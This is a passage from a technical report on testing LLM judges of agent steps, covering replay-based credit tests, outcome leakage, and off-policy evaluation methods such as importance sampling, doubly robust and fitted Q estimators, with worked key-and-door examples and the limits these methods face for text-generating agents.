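In a follow-up on the same failures, Zhang used the hindsight score to choose from almost every step of the episode, then used one new set of rollouts to pick the alternative and another to evaluate it. The success rate was 6.5%, compared with 9.6% when the choice was limited to the original four steps. Zhang did not test the difference for significance, but it gives no sign that the score is good at locating the important step when almost every step is available.

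The same issue affects any method that checks a diagnosis by repairing the diagnosed step. *REFLECT*, for example, has a model name a suspect step, replays the episode with a patch for that diagnosis, and uses a change from failure to success to refine the attribution. A successful repair shows that the patch helps, but showing that the diagnosed step was special also requires testing equally good patches at other steps.

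### What knowing the outcome does to a test

The hindsight scorer reads the word SUCCESS or FAILURE and the start of the episode's final observation. In some tests, this can make a score look better than it is.

A "judge" could ignore the agent's actions and give every step 1 if the episode succeeded and 0 if it failed. Its scores wouldn't distinguish between steps in the same episode. Yet in the key-and-door task under the behaviour policy, its scores for the first step have a correlation of 0.44 with true Q across episodes, because episodes in which the agent takes the key succeed more often. The correlation would be 1 if the reference were each episode's recorded return.

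Zhang's design avoids both problems. The reference comes from new rollouts, so the scorer hasn't seen the outcomes it will be tested against. Because the correlations are computed within each episode, giving higher scores to every step of a successful episode doesn't raise them.

A judge given the outcome can still rank the steps within an episode differently. The final observation might show that the agent put the wrong object on the table, which helps to identify the mistake. Using this information is legitimate when diagnosing a finished episode, but a judge that scores steps while the agent is working won't have it, so a test of such a judge has to withhold it. A judge told that an episode failed may also mark down good actions that were followed by bad luck.

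The most direct way to measure the effect is to score the same steps with and without the outcome. Zhang did this for the hindsight score by deleting the line that contained the outcome and final observation. The chosen step changed in 7 of the 30 failures, but the average success rate after repair stayed at 10.2%. When nearly all steps were candidates, deleting the line changed 13 choices and raised success from 6.5% to 7.3%, a difference well within the noise. Even without the line, the score still uses hindsight because it divides by an average over the whole episode, including later steps.

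### Training with the scores

A short pilot tested whether the outcome information helps in training. Zhang continued training an agent with 1.5 billion parameters for six updates, once with the full hindsight score and once with the hindsight fields withheld. Both versions started by solving 77 of 128 test tasks:

| Updates | With hindsight | Without hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 77 |
| 3 | 72 | 70 |
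| 6 | 70 | 72 |

The difference changed sign between the two checks and was never larger than two tasks. Hindsight also had little chance to help in this test, because only 7 of the 96 groups of training runs contained both better and worse outcomes, and just 9% of steps received nonzero step-level credit. With one random seed, the experiment can't exclude either a useful or a harmful effect.

A larger experiment from the first version was also inconclusive. It trained the 7-billion-parameter policy under seven schemes, with three seeds each, and tested the trained policies on 128 new tasks. The untrained policy solved 42.2%. Training on outcomes alone gave an average of 44.0%, the judge's scores gave 44.5%, and the hindsight scores gave 37.0%. Shuffled versions of the judge's and hindsight scores gave 40.9% and 39.3%. The smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect ranged from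 8 to 36 points, depending on the comparison.

Two other features make these results hard to interpret. A scheme that used a coarse version of the replay results reached only 37.8%, so even credit taken from the reference did not produce a gain in this set-up. The schemes also dropped steps with zero credit from the training data, and their updates per round ranged from 8 to 112. A difference between two schemes could therefore come from the amount of training instead of the quality of the credit.

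HCAPO has done much better in training than in the replay test. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists its success rate on ALFWorld as 87.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, against 72.8% for GRPO. This is compatible with the replay test, which found no detectable alignment, because the test used Zhang's adaptation of HCAPO. Tan and colleagues' original version puts the final state of a successful episode into the prompt, while the adaptation also scores failures and uses its own wording for the outcome. Scores that rank an episode's steps badly can also be useful in training.

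### Planted effects and other replay studies

The true contrasts in ALFWorld are unknown, so agreement between two banks can show only that replay is repeatable. It would not reveal a flaw that affected both banks equally. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), as Zhang describes it, defines a step's effect through the same kind of intervention and rerun, but tests the estimator on synthetic causal models. These are sets of equations that specify how each step affects later ones, so the experimenter knows the true effects and can check whether the estimator recovers them.

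Someone could also run the replay procedure on the key-and-door task to check whether the contrast for taking the key is near 0.64. Passing would show that the estimator works when its assumptions hold. The number of rollouts a real agent needs would still have to be determined separately, because it depends on how large the effects are and how often the agent succeeds.

Some work on training also uses replay. Chen, Sun and colleagues' *Exact Is Easier* (2026) proposes C3, a method for assigning credit among cooperating language model agents. Zhang notes that Chen, Sun and colleagues already recognise the error left by a finite number of rollouts. The two-bank design adds a direct measurement of how much that error changes the values and their order.

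CARL (criticality-aware agentic reinforcement learning), by Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), concerns which steps deserve attention. It compares training that branches from selected points with training that branches from random ones, which is similar to the recovery test's comparison of scored and random steps. CARL also reports that the policy is less certain at critical states than at others, with a Cliff's delta of 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that a random critical state has higher uncertainty than a random non-critical one about 71% of the time.

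Zhang found no comparable benefit from a confidence threshold. The threshold selected the 13.1% of steps where the policy was least confident, and these included only 11.9% of the steps with a nonzero replay contrast. This is weak evidence against CARL's result, because a nonzero contrast at three rollouts per action is a poor indicator of whether a step is critical. A single success among a step's 15 rollouts is enough to produce one, with a contrast of 0.33 if the success belongs to the original action and −0.08 if it belongs to an alternative. Of 1,768 steps, 540 had a nonzero contrast, and randomly reassigning the same successes among the five actions would have produced about 537.

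Li and colleagues instead base credit on the program that decides whether the task succeeded. For a flight booking, this program might check the route, the price and whether the booking went through. An action can receive credit if the record shows that it changed or revealed something the program checks. This links credit to the task's actual reward without using a judge, but Li and colleagues state that it establishes only that a step is eligible for credit, not that it caused the outcome. In the key-and-door task, if the program checked only whether the door had opened, taking the key might receive no credit even though it is the more important decision, an omission that replay could detect.

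### Steps that replay could not measure

The replay procedure needs four distinct alternatives at every step, and a policy that strongly prefers one action may not produce them. This requirement excluded 13.1% of the steps tested for Qwen and 26.8% for Llama. Every step of the key-and-door task would fail it, since each state offers only one alternative.

For Qwen, the excluded steps were those where the original action had an unusually high probability, so the test is least informative about the moments when the agent was most certain, such as when it was stuck in a loop. Requiring only one alternative would include more steps, but the contrast would then depend more on which alternative the policy happened to produce.

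In the earlier set of replays, all 15 rollouts had the same result at 1,204 of 1,768 steps, which forces a contrast of zero. Those steps may still have affected the outcome, because where every rollout failed, the data rule out only differences in success probability larger than 0.63. The rank correlations also exclude episodes in which every contrast is zero, so the published medians describe only episodes with at least one nonzero contrast.

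The contrast also ignores any effect on how soon the agent succeeds, which matters when γ is below 1. The experimenter could compute a discounted reference from the same rollouts by recording when each success occurred.

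## Estimating return from logged episodes

Replay needs an environment that can be restored, but for many deployed agents, only a log of finished episodes from an earlier policy is available. Off-policy evaluation uses such a log to estimate the return another policy would have produced.

In the key-and-door task, the log comes from the behaviour policy, which picks each action with probability 0.5 and has an average return of 0.27. The target policy's true value is 0.6084, so averaging the logged returns gives less than half that value.

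### Reweighting the episodes

One solution is to count an episode more heavily if the target policy would have produced it more often. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, applied this old statistical technique, importance sampling, to reinforcement learning. With π for the target policy and b for the behaviour policy, an episode's importance weight is

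w = [π(a₀|s₀) / b(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × …

and the estimate from n episodes with returns G₁ to Gₙ is

V̂ = (w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ) / n

The environment's own probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. Nobody has to know how often the door opens.

The behaviour policy produces each of the four possible paths a quarter of the time:

| Path | Weight | Average return |
|---|---|---|
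| key, open | 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 | 0.72 |
| key, wait | 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 | 0.18 |
| search, open | 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36 | 0.09 |
| search, wait | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.09 |

The weights average 1, and the weighted returns average

(3.24 × 0.72 + 0.36 × 0.18 + 0.36 × 0.09 + 0.04 × 0.09) / 4 = 0.6084

This is exactly the target policy's value, although the target policy never acted.

The result depends on several assumptions. The most basic is coverage: the behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy might take. Suppose it always opened the door in B. The log would then contain no episodes of taking the key and waiting, which make up 9% of the target policy's episodes, and the estimate would average 0.5922. The average weight would also fall to 0.91, so an average far from 1 is a useful warning. (An average near 1 is weaker evidence, because an agent may differ from the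 log in ways that matter only rarely.)

The formula also requires the probability that the behaviour policy gave to each action. If the log doesn't record these probabilities, someone has to estimate them. The target policy must not depend on the episodes used to evaluate it, since a policy chosen for doing well on those episodes will look better than it is. The behaviour policy must not have used relevant information that the log omits.

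A single success on the path "key, open" contributes 3.24 × 0.9 = 2.916 to the average, more than three times the largest possible return. The self-normalised form, which Precup and colleagues call weighted importance sampling, avoids such values by dividing by the sum of the weights:

V̂ = (w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Weighted importance sampling takes a weighted average of the logged returns, so its estimate can't fall outside their range. The estimate is biased in small samples. With one episode, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate is just the return logged under the behaviour policy. The bias disappears as the log grows.

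Unequal weights also waste data, because the estimate depends mostly on the quarter of episodes in which the agent took the key and opened the door. The effective sample size measures this loss:

n_eff = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

In the example, the average squared weight is 2.69, so the effective sample size is about n / 2.69, or 37% of the episodes. Each further decision of the same kind would divide that share by 1.64, which is why long episodes are such a problem. The effective sample size is only a rule of thumb because it ignores the returns. For 1,000 logged episodes it is 372, but the self-normalised estimate is about as precise as one from 450 new episodes of the target policy, and the ordinary estimate is only about as precise as one from 133.

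Precup and colleagues also introduced a per-decision form, which weights each reward only by the actions that came before it or produced it:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ w₀:ₜ rₜ

Here w₀:ₜ is the product of the ratios up to step t of episode i. Later actions can't have affected the reward at step t, so their ratios would only add noise. This form doesn't change the estimate in the key-and-door task, where the only reward comes at the end. If picking up the key gave an immediate reward, that reward would have a weight of 1.8 instead of 3.24 or 0.36.

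The same approach can estimate Q for a single step. The first action needs no weight because Q takes it as given. Among the episodes that begin with the key, half continue with "open" (weight 1.8) and half with "wait" (weight 0.2):

0.5 × 1.8 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.666

This directly checks the judge's score of 0.9 for taking the key, and it works because every episode in the log starts in state A.

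### Fitting a value function to the log

The direct method estimates Q from the log and averages it over the target policy's first actions. A common way to do this is fitted Q evaluation, introduced in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019). It starts with an estimate of 0 for every action and repeats two steps:

1. For each logged step, compute y = r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q̂(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and the sum covers the actions available there.
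2. Fit a new Q̂ that predicts y from the state and action.

In the key-and-door task, the first pass estimates the success rates in B and C, such as 0.8 for opening the door in B. The second pass uses those rates to calculate the key's Q in A, which comes out at its true value of 0.666. The method doesn't use the behaviour policy's probabilities, so it also works on logs that don't record them.

In larger problems, most states appear in the log once or never, so the fitted function has to generalise. If it can't represent the true Q, the estimate will be biased. Jiang and Li (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that this bias is generally hard to quantify from the data.

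A judge appears to offer a shortcut, since its scores could simply take the place of the fitted Q. In the example this gives

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85

which is 40% above the true value of 0.6084. The judge puts the actions in A and B in the right order, but that doesn't help here, because the direct method uses the size of the scores.

### Correcting the scores with logged outcomes

The doubly robust estimator starts from a value model and uses weighted outcomes to correct it. Jiang and Li extended it from single decisions to sequences. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give an equivalent formula without recursion. For one episode it is

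V̂(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ w₀:ₜ [rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

where V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the target policy's actions, and is 0 once the episode has ended. The bracket is the one-step error. It compares the model's prediction for an action with the reward that followed plus the model's value for the next state.

The estimate is right on average if either the model or the weights are right. If Q̂ is the true Q, the one-step errors average zero after every action, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the weights are right, the weighted errors add up on average to the true value minus the model's estimate. For the judge, the weighted errors average −0.06565 at the first step and −0.17595 at the second. Adding these to its estimate gives 0.85 − 0.06565 − 0.17595 = 0.6084.

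Individual episodes can be far from this average. On the path "key, open", the judge's value for state B is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905, so the first correction is

1.8 × (0.9 × 0.905 − 0.9) = −0.1539

The second correction depends on whether the door opens:

Success: 0.85 − 0.1539 + 0.9 × 3.24 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.8419

Failure: 0.85 − 0.1539 + 0.9 × 3.24 × (0 − 0.95) = −2.0741

No episode of this task can have a negative return, so the second figure makes sense only as part of an average. It is negative because the judge considered failure unlikely, and the large weight multiplies that prediction error. The two outcomes differ by 2.916, the same difference as in ordinary importance sampling, where they contribute 2.916 and 0.

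Better scores wouldn't narrow that gap. Jiang and Li show that errors in Q̂ add variance only through the behaviour policy's random choice of actions, while the randomness of the environment remains. Even with the true Q, the same two episodes would give 1.1916 and −1.7244. The scores help by removing predictable differences between paths:

| Estimator | Variance per episode |
|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | 1.338 |
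| Self-normalised importance sampling, in a large log | 0.394 |
| Doubly robust, with the judge's scores | 0.396 |
| Doubly robust, with the true Q | 0.347 |
| Running the target policy itself | 0.177 |

Dividing these figures by the number of episodes gives the variance of the final estimate.

Thomas and Brunskill accept a little bias to reduce variance. Their weighted doubly robust estimator divides each importance weight by the sum of the weights at that step. Another of their estimators, MAGIC, blends this one with estimates that rely more on the model, and aims to minimize mean squared error. In their simulations, MAGIC's error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods.

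Jiang and Li also require Q̂ to be independent of the episodes used to correct it. A judge that reads an episode's outcome before scoring violates this requirement, because it can match its last score to the outcome, which leaves no final error to correct.

### Comparing policies by judge reward and by return

These estimators let us test a judge in several ways. If its scores are meant as rewards, we can use the log to estimate the average discounted total of the judge's scores and the average true return for each of several policies. If the judge is good, both averages should rank the policies in the same order.

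The two policies that the judge put in the wrong order earlier in the report show how this works:

| Policy | Paths with nonzero weight | Judge total | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always key, then wait | key, wait (4) | 1.35 | 0.18 |
| Key half the time | key, open (2); search, wait (2) | 1.21 | 0.405 |

We can detect the judge's mistake from the behaviour policy's log, without running either of the policies being compared. With 1,000 episodes, ordinary importance sampling would estimate the 0.225 difference in return with a standard error of about 0.036.

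The test can detect that a judge would favour the wrong policy, but not which step caused the error. It also covers only the policies being compared. If they all behave the same way in state C, the judge's mistaken preference there can't affect their ranking.

Using one log for both averages can also make the judge look more accurate than it is. If the log happens to contain unusually many episodes of taking the key and waiting, the first policy's judge total and estimated return both rise. Estimating the judge totals from one half of the log and the returns from the other avoids this shared noise.

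### Checking whether the judge's errors average to zero

If the scores are meant as Q-values, we can test them with the one-step errors from the doubly robust formula. For the judge, the weighted, discounted sum of these errors averages −0.2416 per episode, with a standard deviation of about 0.63. With 100 logged episodes, the standard error would be 0.063, small enough to show that the judge overestimates the target policy's value.

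An average of zero would not show that the individual scores are right. Suppose another judge gives the true Q everywhere except in B, where it scores "open" 0.73 and "wait" 0.83. The target policy opens nine times in ten, so this judge's value for B is

0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.83 = 0.74

which is correct. Its errors are +0.07 for opening and −0.63 for waiting, and under the target policy they cancel exactly. The judge passes the test, yet an agent that followed its advice in B would succeed 20% of the time instead of 80%.

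Averaging the errors within groups of steps can reveal the problem. For the true Q, the errors average zero in every group defined by the state and action, so an average clearly different from zero means the scores are wrong somewhere in the group. For example, 256 logged episodes would include about 64 in which the agent took the key and opened the door. The original judge's score of 0.95 for opening is 0.15 too high, and the average error over those 64 episodes would estimate this gap with a standard error of 0.05. Narrower groups can locate smaller faults but contain fewer steps.

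More generally, a tester can multiply each error by a function of the state and action before averaging. The choice of function determines which faults the test can find. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) chooses among several candidate Q functions by using the candidates themselves as the multipliers. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) uses the differences between candidates. If one candidate is the true Q, its difference from another candidate is the other candidate's error, so the multiplier is largest where the other candidate is most wrong.

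This method detects the fault in the judge that prefers waiting in B if the true Q is among the alternatives. The average product of error and difference then has an absolute value of 0.10, whereas the true Q's errors average zero whatever they are multiplied by. But if every available judge has the same scores in B, the differences there are all zero and the method misses the fault.

Squaring the errors would stop positive and negative ones from cancelling, but van der Laan and colleagues explain that the average squared one-step error equals the squared error of interest plus the variance of the outcome. When the next state is random, that variance depends on the candidate's own scores.

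For example, suppose γ is 1 and an action leads with equal probability to a state where success is certain or to one where failure is certain. The true values of the states are 1 and 0, and the action's Q is 0.5. These true values have an average squared temporal-difference error of 0.25 at the first step and 0 at the second. A judge that also gives the action 0.5, but gives the states 0.75 and 0.25, has an average of 0.0625 at each step. The judge's total error is half as large, even though its values for the states are wrong.

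*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) gives two further reasons to distrust small one-step errors. The first is that errors in neighbouring states can cancel each other out. The judge's score for taking the key is 0.234 too high, but its one-step error there is only −0.0855 because the judge also overvalues state B. Most of the excess appears only at the next step, when the real reward arrives.

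The second is missing data. Suppose again that the behaviour policy always opened the door in B, and that a judge gives "wait" in B a score of 1. The judge's value for B is then 0.82. If the judge scores taking the key at 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.738, it has no error on any action in the log, though the true Q for taking the key is 0.666.

Fujimoto and colleagues also found this in experiments on standard control tasks. Value functions that they trained to minimise the one-step error had lower one-step errors than those from fitted Q evaluation, but were further from the true values. This held even with a million steps from the policy under evaluation, and data from other policies made it worse.

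### Checking whether the judge reduces variance

An evaluator can also put the judge's scores in a doubly robust estimator and see whether the variance falls. If the importance weights are correct, bad scores can add variance but not bias. In the running example, the judge's scores cut the variance from 1.338 with ordinary importance sampling to 0.396, close to the 0.347 possible with the true Q.

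Treating the reduction in variance as evidence for the judge would be very misleading, because the judge's scores are all too high. Self-normalising the weights reduces the variance just as much without any judge. Giving every action at a step the same score is an even better control. If every action at the second step scores 0.85 and every action at the first step scores 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, the variance is 0.354. These scores contain no information about which action is better, yet they reduce the variance more than the judge's scores do.

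The test also depends heavily on scale. If the judge gave the same scores on a scale from 0 to 10 and nobody converted them, the variance would rise to about 122. A fairer test would fit a scale and an offset on separate episodes, then compare the judge with a constant fitted the same way.

Even this test would mainly check the scores on heavily weighted paths. Replacing the judge's two scores in C with the correct value of 0.1 reduces the variance only from 0.396 to 0.393, because the target policy rarely reaches C. The test can therefore show that a judge is useful for estimating one policy's return, but it is a weak check on the judge's scores for steps that policy seldom takes.

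### Which estimators work best

All these tests need a reasonably good estimator, but none has proved reliable across all benchmark settings. In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) compared 33 estimators in eight environments, from small graphs to an Atari driving game. They ran the target policy 10,000 times to find its true value, then counted how often each estimator's error was within 10% of the best one's.

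| Estimator | Near the best | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation | 30.0% | Value models that fit the task badly |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 23.7% | Random environments, very different policies |
| Self-normalised per-decision importance sampling | 4.7% | Short episodes, similar policies |

Doubly robust methods often did worse than the direct method when the environment was random or the behaviour policy's probabilities had to be estimated. They did clearly better when there was plenty of data or the value model was badly wrong. The second case matters for judges, whose scores may have the wrong scale. In the Atari game, where episodes ran to 1,000 steps, no direct method was convincingly better than averaging the behaviour policy's returns.

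The difference between the policies can affect the error more than the length of the episodes does. Starting from short episodes and similar policies, Voloshin and colleagues found that lengthening the episodes raised the error about tenfold, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies raised it about a hundredfold.

Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested how well estimators rank policies on DOPE, a benchmark of simulated robots and mazes. They ran each policy at least 1,000 times to measure its true value. The rank correlation between estimated and true values was 0.69 when the data were broad and the policies had been trained on them, but fell to 0.25 with narrower data and less closely related policies.

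Fitted Q evaluation and learned models of the environment clearly beat importance sampling in favourable conditions. In harder conditions, a version of fitted Q evaluation had the smallest errors, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimation ranked the policies better. DOPE doesn't supply the behaviour policy's probabilities, so its results for importance sampling also reflect errors in estimating them. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used the true probabilities and a more varied set of policies.

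In DOPE, fitted Q evaluation severely overestimated poor policies on the tasks where it did badly. A tester who used its estimates as the reference value could mistake a judge that also overestimates those policies for an accurate one.

Learned models of the environment have improved since the early benchmarks. Voloshin and colleagues found them among the worst direct methods in complex tasks, but *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) described one kind, energy-based transition models, as the state of the art on DOPE.

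In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) propose ADWM, which learns from logs to simulate the environment's responses, then lets the new agent act in that simulation. They tested it on question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and real returns over six settings.

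| Estimator | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| ADWM | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Another direct method | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Ordinary importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |

The 0.48 for self-normalised importance sampling is less encouraging than it looks, because Liu, Xiong and colleagues attribute the method's positive correlations to ties among numbers too small for the computer to represent as different values.

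ADWM's result is promising, but the test was fairly easy. Five of the six settings compared only five versions of one agent, which took a random action 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Ranking them by how rarely they acted randomly would probably have worked well too. With so few policies, the correlations are also very uncertain. The 95% interval for ADWM's lowest result runs from −0.91 to 1. Rank correlation also doesn't test whether the estimated returns are the right size.

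Choosing an estimator is hard because the true return is unknown. Liu, Zhao and colleagues point out that off-policy evaluation can help choose a training algorithm's settings, but the evaluation method has its own settings, which must also be chosen. The methods for choosing among candidate Q functions were designed for this problem. The simplest version of van der Laan and colleagues' method often chose more accurately than Liu, Zhao and colleagues' method in tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the two performed similarly on DOPE tasks.

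### When the log omits something the agent knew

More data and a better estimator don't help if the behaviour policy acted on information that is missing from the log. A customer-service agent might have seen an account note that wasn't logged, or a human operator might have taken over after hearing something on the phone. If the missing information also affects the outcome, it is a hidden confounder. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) formalises this by splitting the state into an observed and an unobserved part. The behaviour policy can use both, while the target policy uses only the observed part.

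Suppose the lock in state B is good half the time and stiff the other half. With the key, "open" succeeds every time on a good lock and 60% of the time on a stiff one, so its overall success rate is still 0.8. The behaviour policy receives a hint about the lock that the log omits, and it chooses "open" with probability 0.9 when the lock is good and 0.1 when it is stiff.

The behaviour policy still opens the door half the time overall, so the log looks the same as before, and weights based on that overall rate still average 1. But most of the logged attempts involved a good lock:

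(0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6) / 0.5 = 0.96

An agent without the hint would succeed only 80% of the time, yet the judge's score of 0.95 would look almost perfect. Fitted Q evaluation would have the same error, so its agreement with importance sampling would not show that either estimate is correct.

There is a simple fix if the log recorded the probability of each action at the moment the agent chose it. Opening then has a weight of 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 when the lock is good and 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 when it is stiff. The weighted successes from opening come to

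0.5 × 0.9 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 9 × 0.6 = 0.72

which is the correct 0.9 × 0.8. The hint itself can stay secret, provided that the behaviour policy sometimes takes each action whatever the hint is. Recomputing the probabilities later from an incomplete prompt would not work.

Even without those probabilities, the log can be used to bound the true success rate of "open". The agent tried to open the door in half the episodes in B, and 96% of those attempts succeeded. In the other half it waited, and opening the door might have succeeded in all of those episodes or in none. The true success rate must therefore lie between 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48 and 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 = 0.98. This range includes both the correct 0.8 and the judge's 0.95, so the log can't be used to rule out either value.

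Narrower bounds require an assumption about how strongly the hidden information influenced the agent. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives such bounds for tasks that continue indefinitely. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) compute worst-case bounds for cases where the hidden information affects only one of many decisions, in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*. In simulations of treatment for sepsis and support for autistic children, they found that some conclusions were unreliable and others would hold despite the missing information. For an agent's log, the one-decision assumption might be reasonable if a human intervened once per episode, but not if a missing instruction influenced every step.

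## Why logged-data estimates fail when actions are text

Off-policy evaluation works in the key-and-door task because each episode has only two decisions, the log contains every possible action, and we know how likely each policy is to take each one. A language model agent's log usually meets none of these conditions.

### Too many decisions

Each decision in the running example divides the usable share of the log (its effective sample size as a share of all episodes) by 1.64. If a longer task consisted of similar decisions, the share would shrink quickly:

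| Decisions per episode | Usable share of the log |
|---|---|
| 2 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.7% |
| 50 | About 2 in 100 billion |

With 50 decisions, someone would need about 55 billion logged episodes to match the information in a single episode of the target policy.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this the curse of horizon and show that it can make importance sampling fail even on a trivial problem. Suppose a task has one state and two actions, the behaviour policy chooses at random, and the target policy always takes the first action. The target policy should be easy to evaluate, because even a modest log has many examples of both actions. But importance sampling gives zero weight to any episode that contains the second action, which is all but one in 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) episodes of 50 steps.

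Importance sampling fails here because it ignores that all the episodes pass through the same state. Methods that learn a value for each state can use this, but it helps them much less when the state is a whole transcript, because transcripts never recur.

The curse is mild when the two policies are very similar. If the target policy chose the better action with probability 0.55 instead of 0.9, each decision would divide the usable share by only 1.01, leaving 61% after 50 decisions. But a language model's reply has many tokens, and *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) notes that the weight of a whole text is the product of its tokens' ratios. If an episode had 50 replies of 100 tokens each, and each token divided the usable share by 1.01, less than one part in a billion trillion would remain.

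Measured results are about as bad. When Liu and colleagues tested ADWM, the learned simulator from the previous section, importance weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, although episodes averaged only 6 to 30 steps. On a question-answering task where scores run from 0 to 1, one doubly robust estimate had a magnitude of about 6 × 10²⁰.

Training methods avoid these products by changing the importance weights. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean of a turn's token ratios, which stops long turns from having extreme weights. Li and colleagues had found that ratios for formatting tokens varied widely shortly before a training run collapsed, although those tokens hardly mattered to the model's reasoning.

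Averaging the ratios can make training more stable, but it biases evaluation. In the key-and-door task, weighting each episode by the geometric mean of its two ratios gives a self-normalised estimate of 0.46. This is between the behaviour policy's value of 0.27 and the target policy's value of 0.6084, and more data wouldn't bring it closer to the target policy's value.

### Actions that never appear in the log

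A language model that samples its replies gives nearly every string some probability, so the coverage condition can hold in theory. But Gonuguntla (2026) points out in *The Replay Gap* that this probability is extremely small for most of what another model would write.

Suppose the target policy writes a certain command 10% of the time, and the behaviour policy writes it with probability 10⁻¹². A log that visits the relevant state a million times has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing the command, which would then have a weight of 10¹¹. The estimator is right on average only because of these rare logs, and any log we are likely to collect will omit the command's contribution.

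Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, call such gaps "audit blind spots". Collecting more episodes from the behaviour policy doesn't help if that policy never visits a state-action pair. They propose adding a limited number of live trials, concentrated on what the target policy does often and the log rarely contains. In the key-and-door task, if the behaviour policy always opened the door in B, live trials of waiting in B would supply the missing 0.0162 of the target policy's value.

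This method improved estimates in a grid world, a simulated lunar lander and a driving task. In these settings, a program can count how often each region appears in the log. For a text agent, someone would first have to decide which transcripts and commands are similar enough to count together.

### Probabilities that nobody recorded

Some providers don't supply the action probabilities that importance weights need. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a guide to using Claude through OpenAI's library, lists the log probabilities field as always empty. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message saying reasoning models don't support log probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user of Google's forum reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not.

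A reasoning model can also reach the same command through many different lines of reasoning, so the command's probability is an average over all of them. Even if a provider returned the probabilities of the visible tokens, these would be conditional on the one line of reasoning the model produced.

The temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, can also make the probabilities useless. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so one reply has probability 1 and every other reply has probability 0. The log then contains no alternatives to that reply.

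Using the model's ordinary token probabilities instead can make the estimate worse. Suppose the model behind the behaviour policy gives "key" and "open" probabilities just above 0.5, with "search" and "wait" as the respective alternatives. At temperature 0, it takes the key and opens the door in every episode, for an average return of 0.72. The correct weight is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an estimate of 0.58 because the other three paths are missing. The ordinary probabilities give a weight of about 3.24 and an estimate of 2.3, more than twice the largest possible return.

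The importance-sampling baselines in the ADWM tests have this flaw. The behaviour policies ran at temperature 0, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the token probabilities they used were only proxies.

### Many strings, one action

"Take the key" and "pick up the key" have the same effect, but importance sampling treats them as different actions. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) identifies this as a cause of inefficient value estimates, because evidence about one wording isn't used for the other.

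Suppose that when the behaviour policy takes the key, it writes "take the key" half the time and "pick up the key" the other half, while the target policy always writes "take the key" when it takes the key. The ratio for "take the key" is 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6, and the ratio for "pick up the key" is 0. The estimate is still right on average, but the difference in wording alone means that this decision divides the usable share of the log by 3.26 instead of 1.64. If the behaviour policy never used the target policy's wording, coverage would fail even if the log often showed agents taking the key.

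Grouping strings that mean the same thing is the obvious solution, but mistakes in grouping bias the estimate. Suppose the group "open the door" contains turning the key, which always works, and pushing the door, which works 60% of the time. The behaviour policy does each half the time, so the group succeeds 80% of the time. If the target policy only pushes, its true success rate is 60%, but the estimate from the grouped log is still 80%.

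Grouping actions is safe if all the actions in a group have the same consequences, or if both policies use them in the same proportions. Checking the first condition requires knowing those consequences, which are what the evaluation is meant to measure. Similar wording is a poor guide, since adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. If a language model does the grouping, it may make the same mistakes as the judge, so the two could agree and both be wrong.

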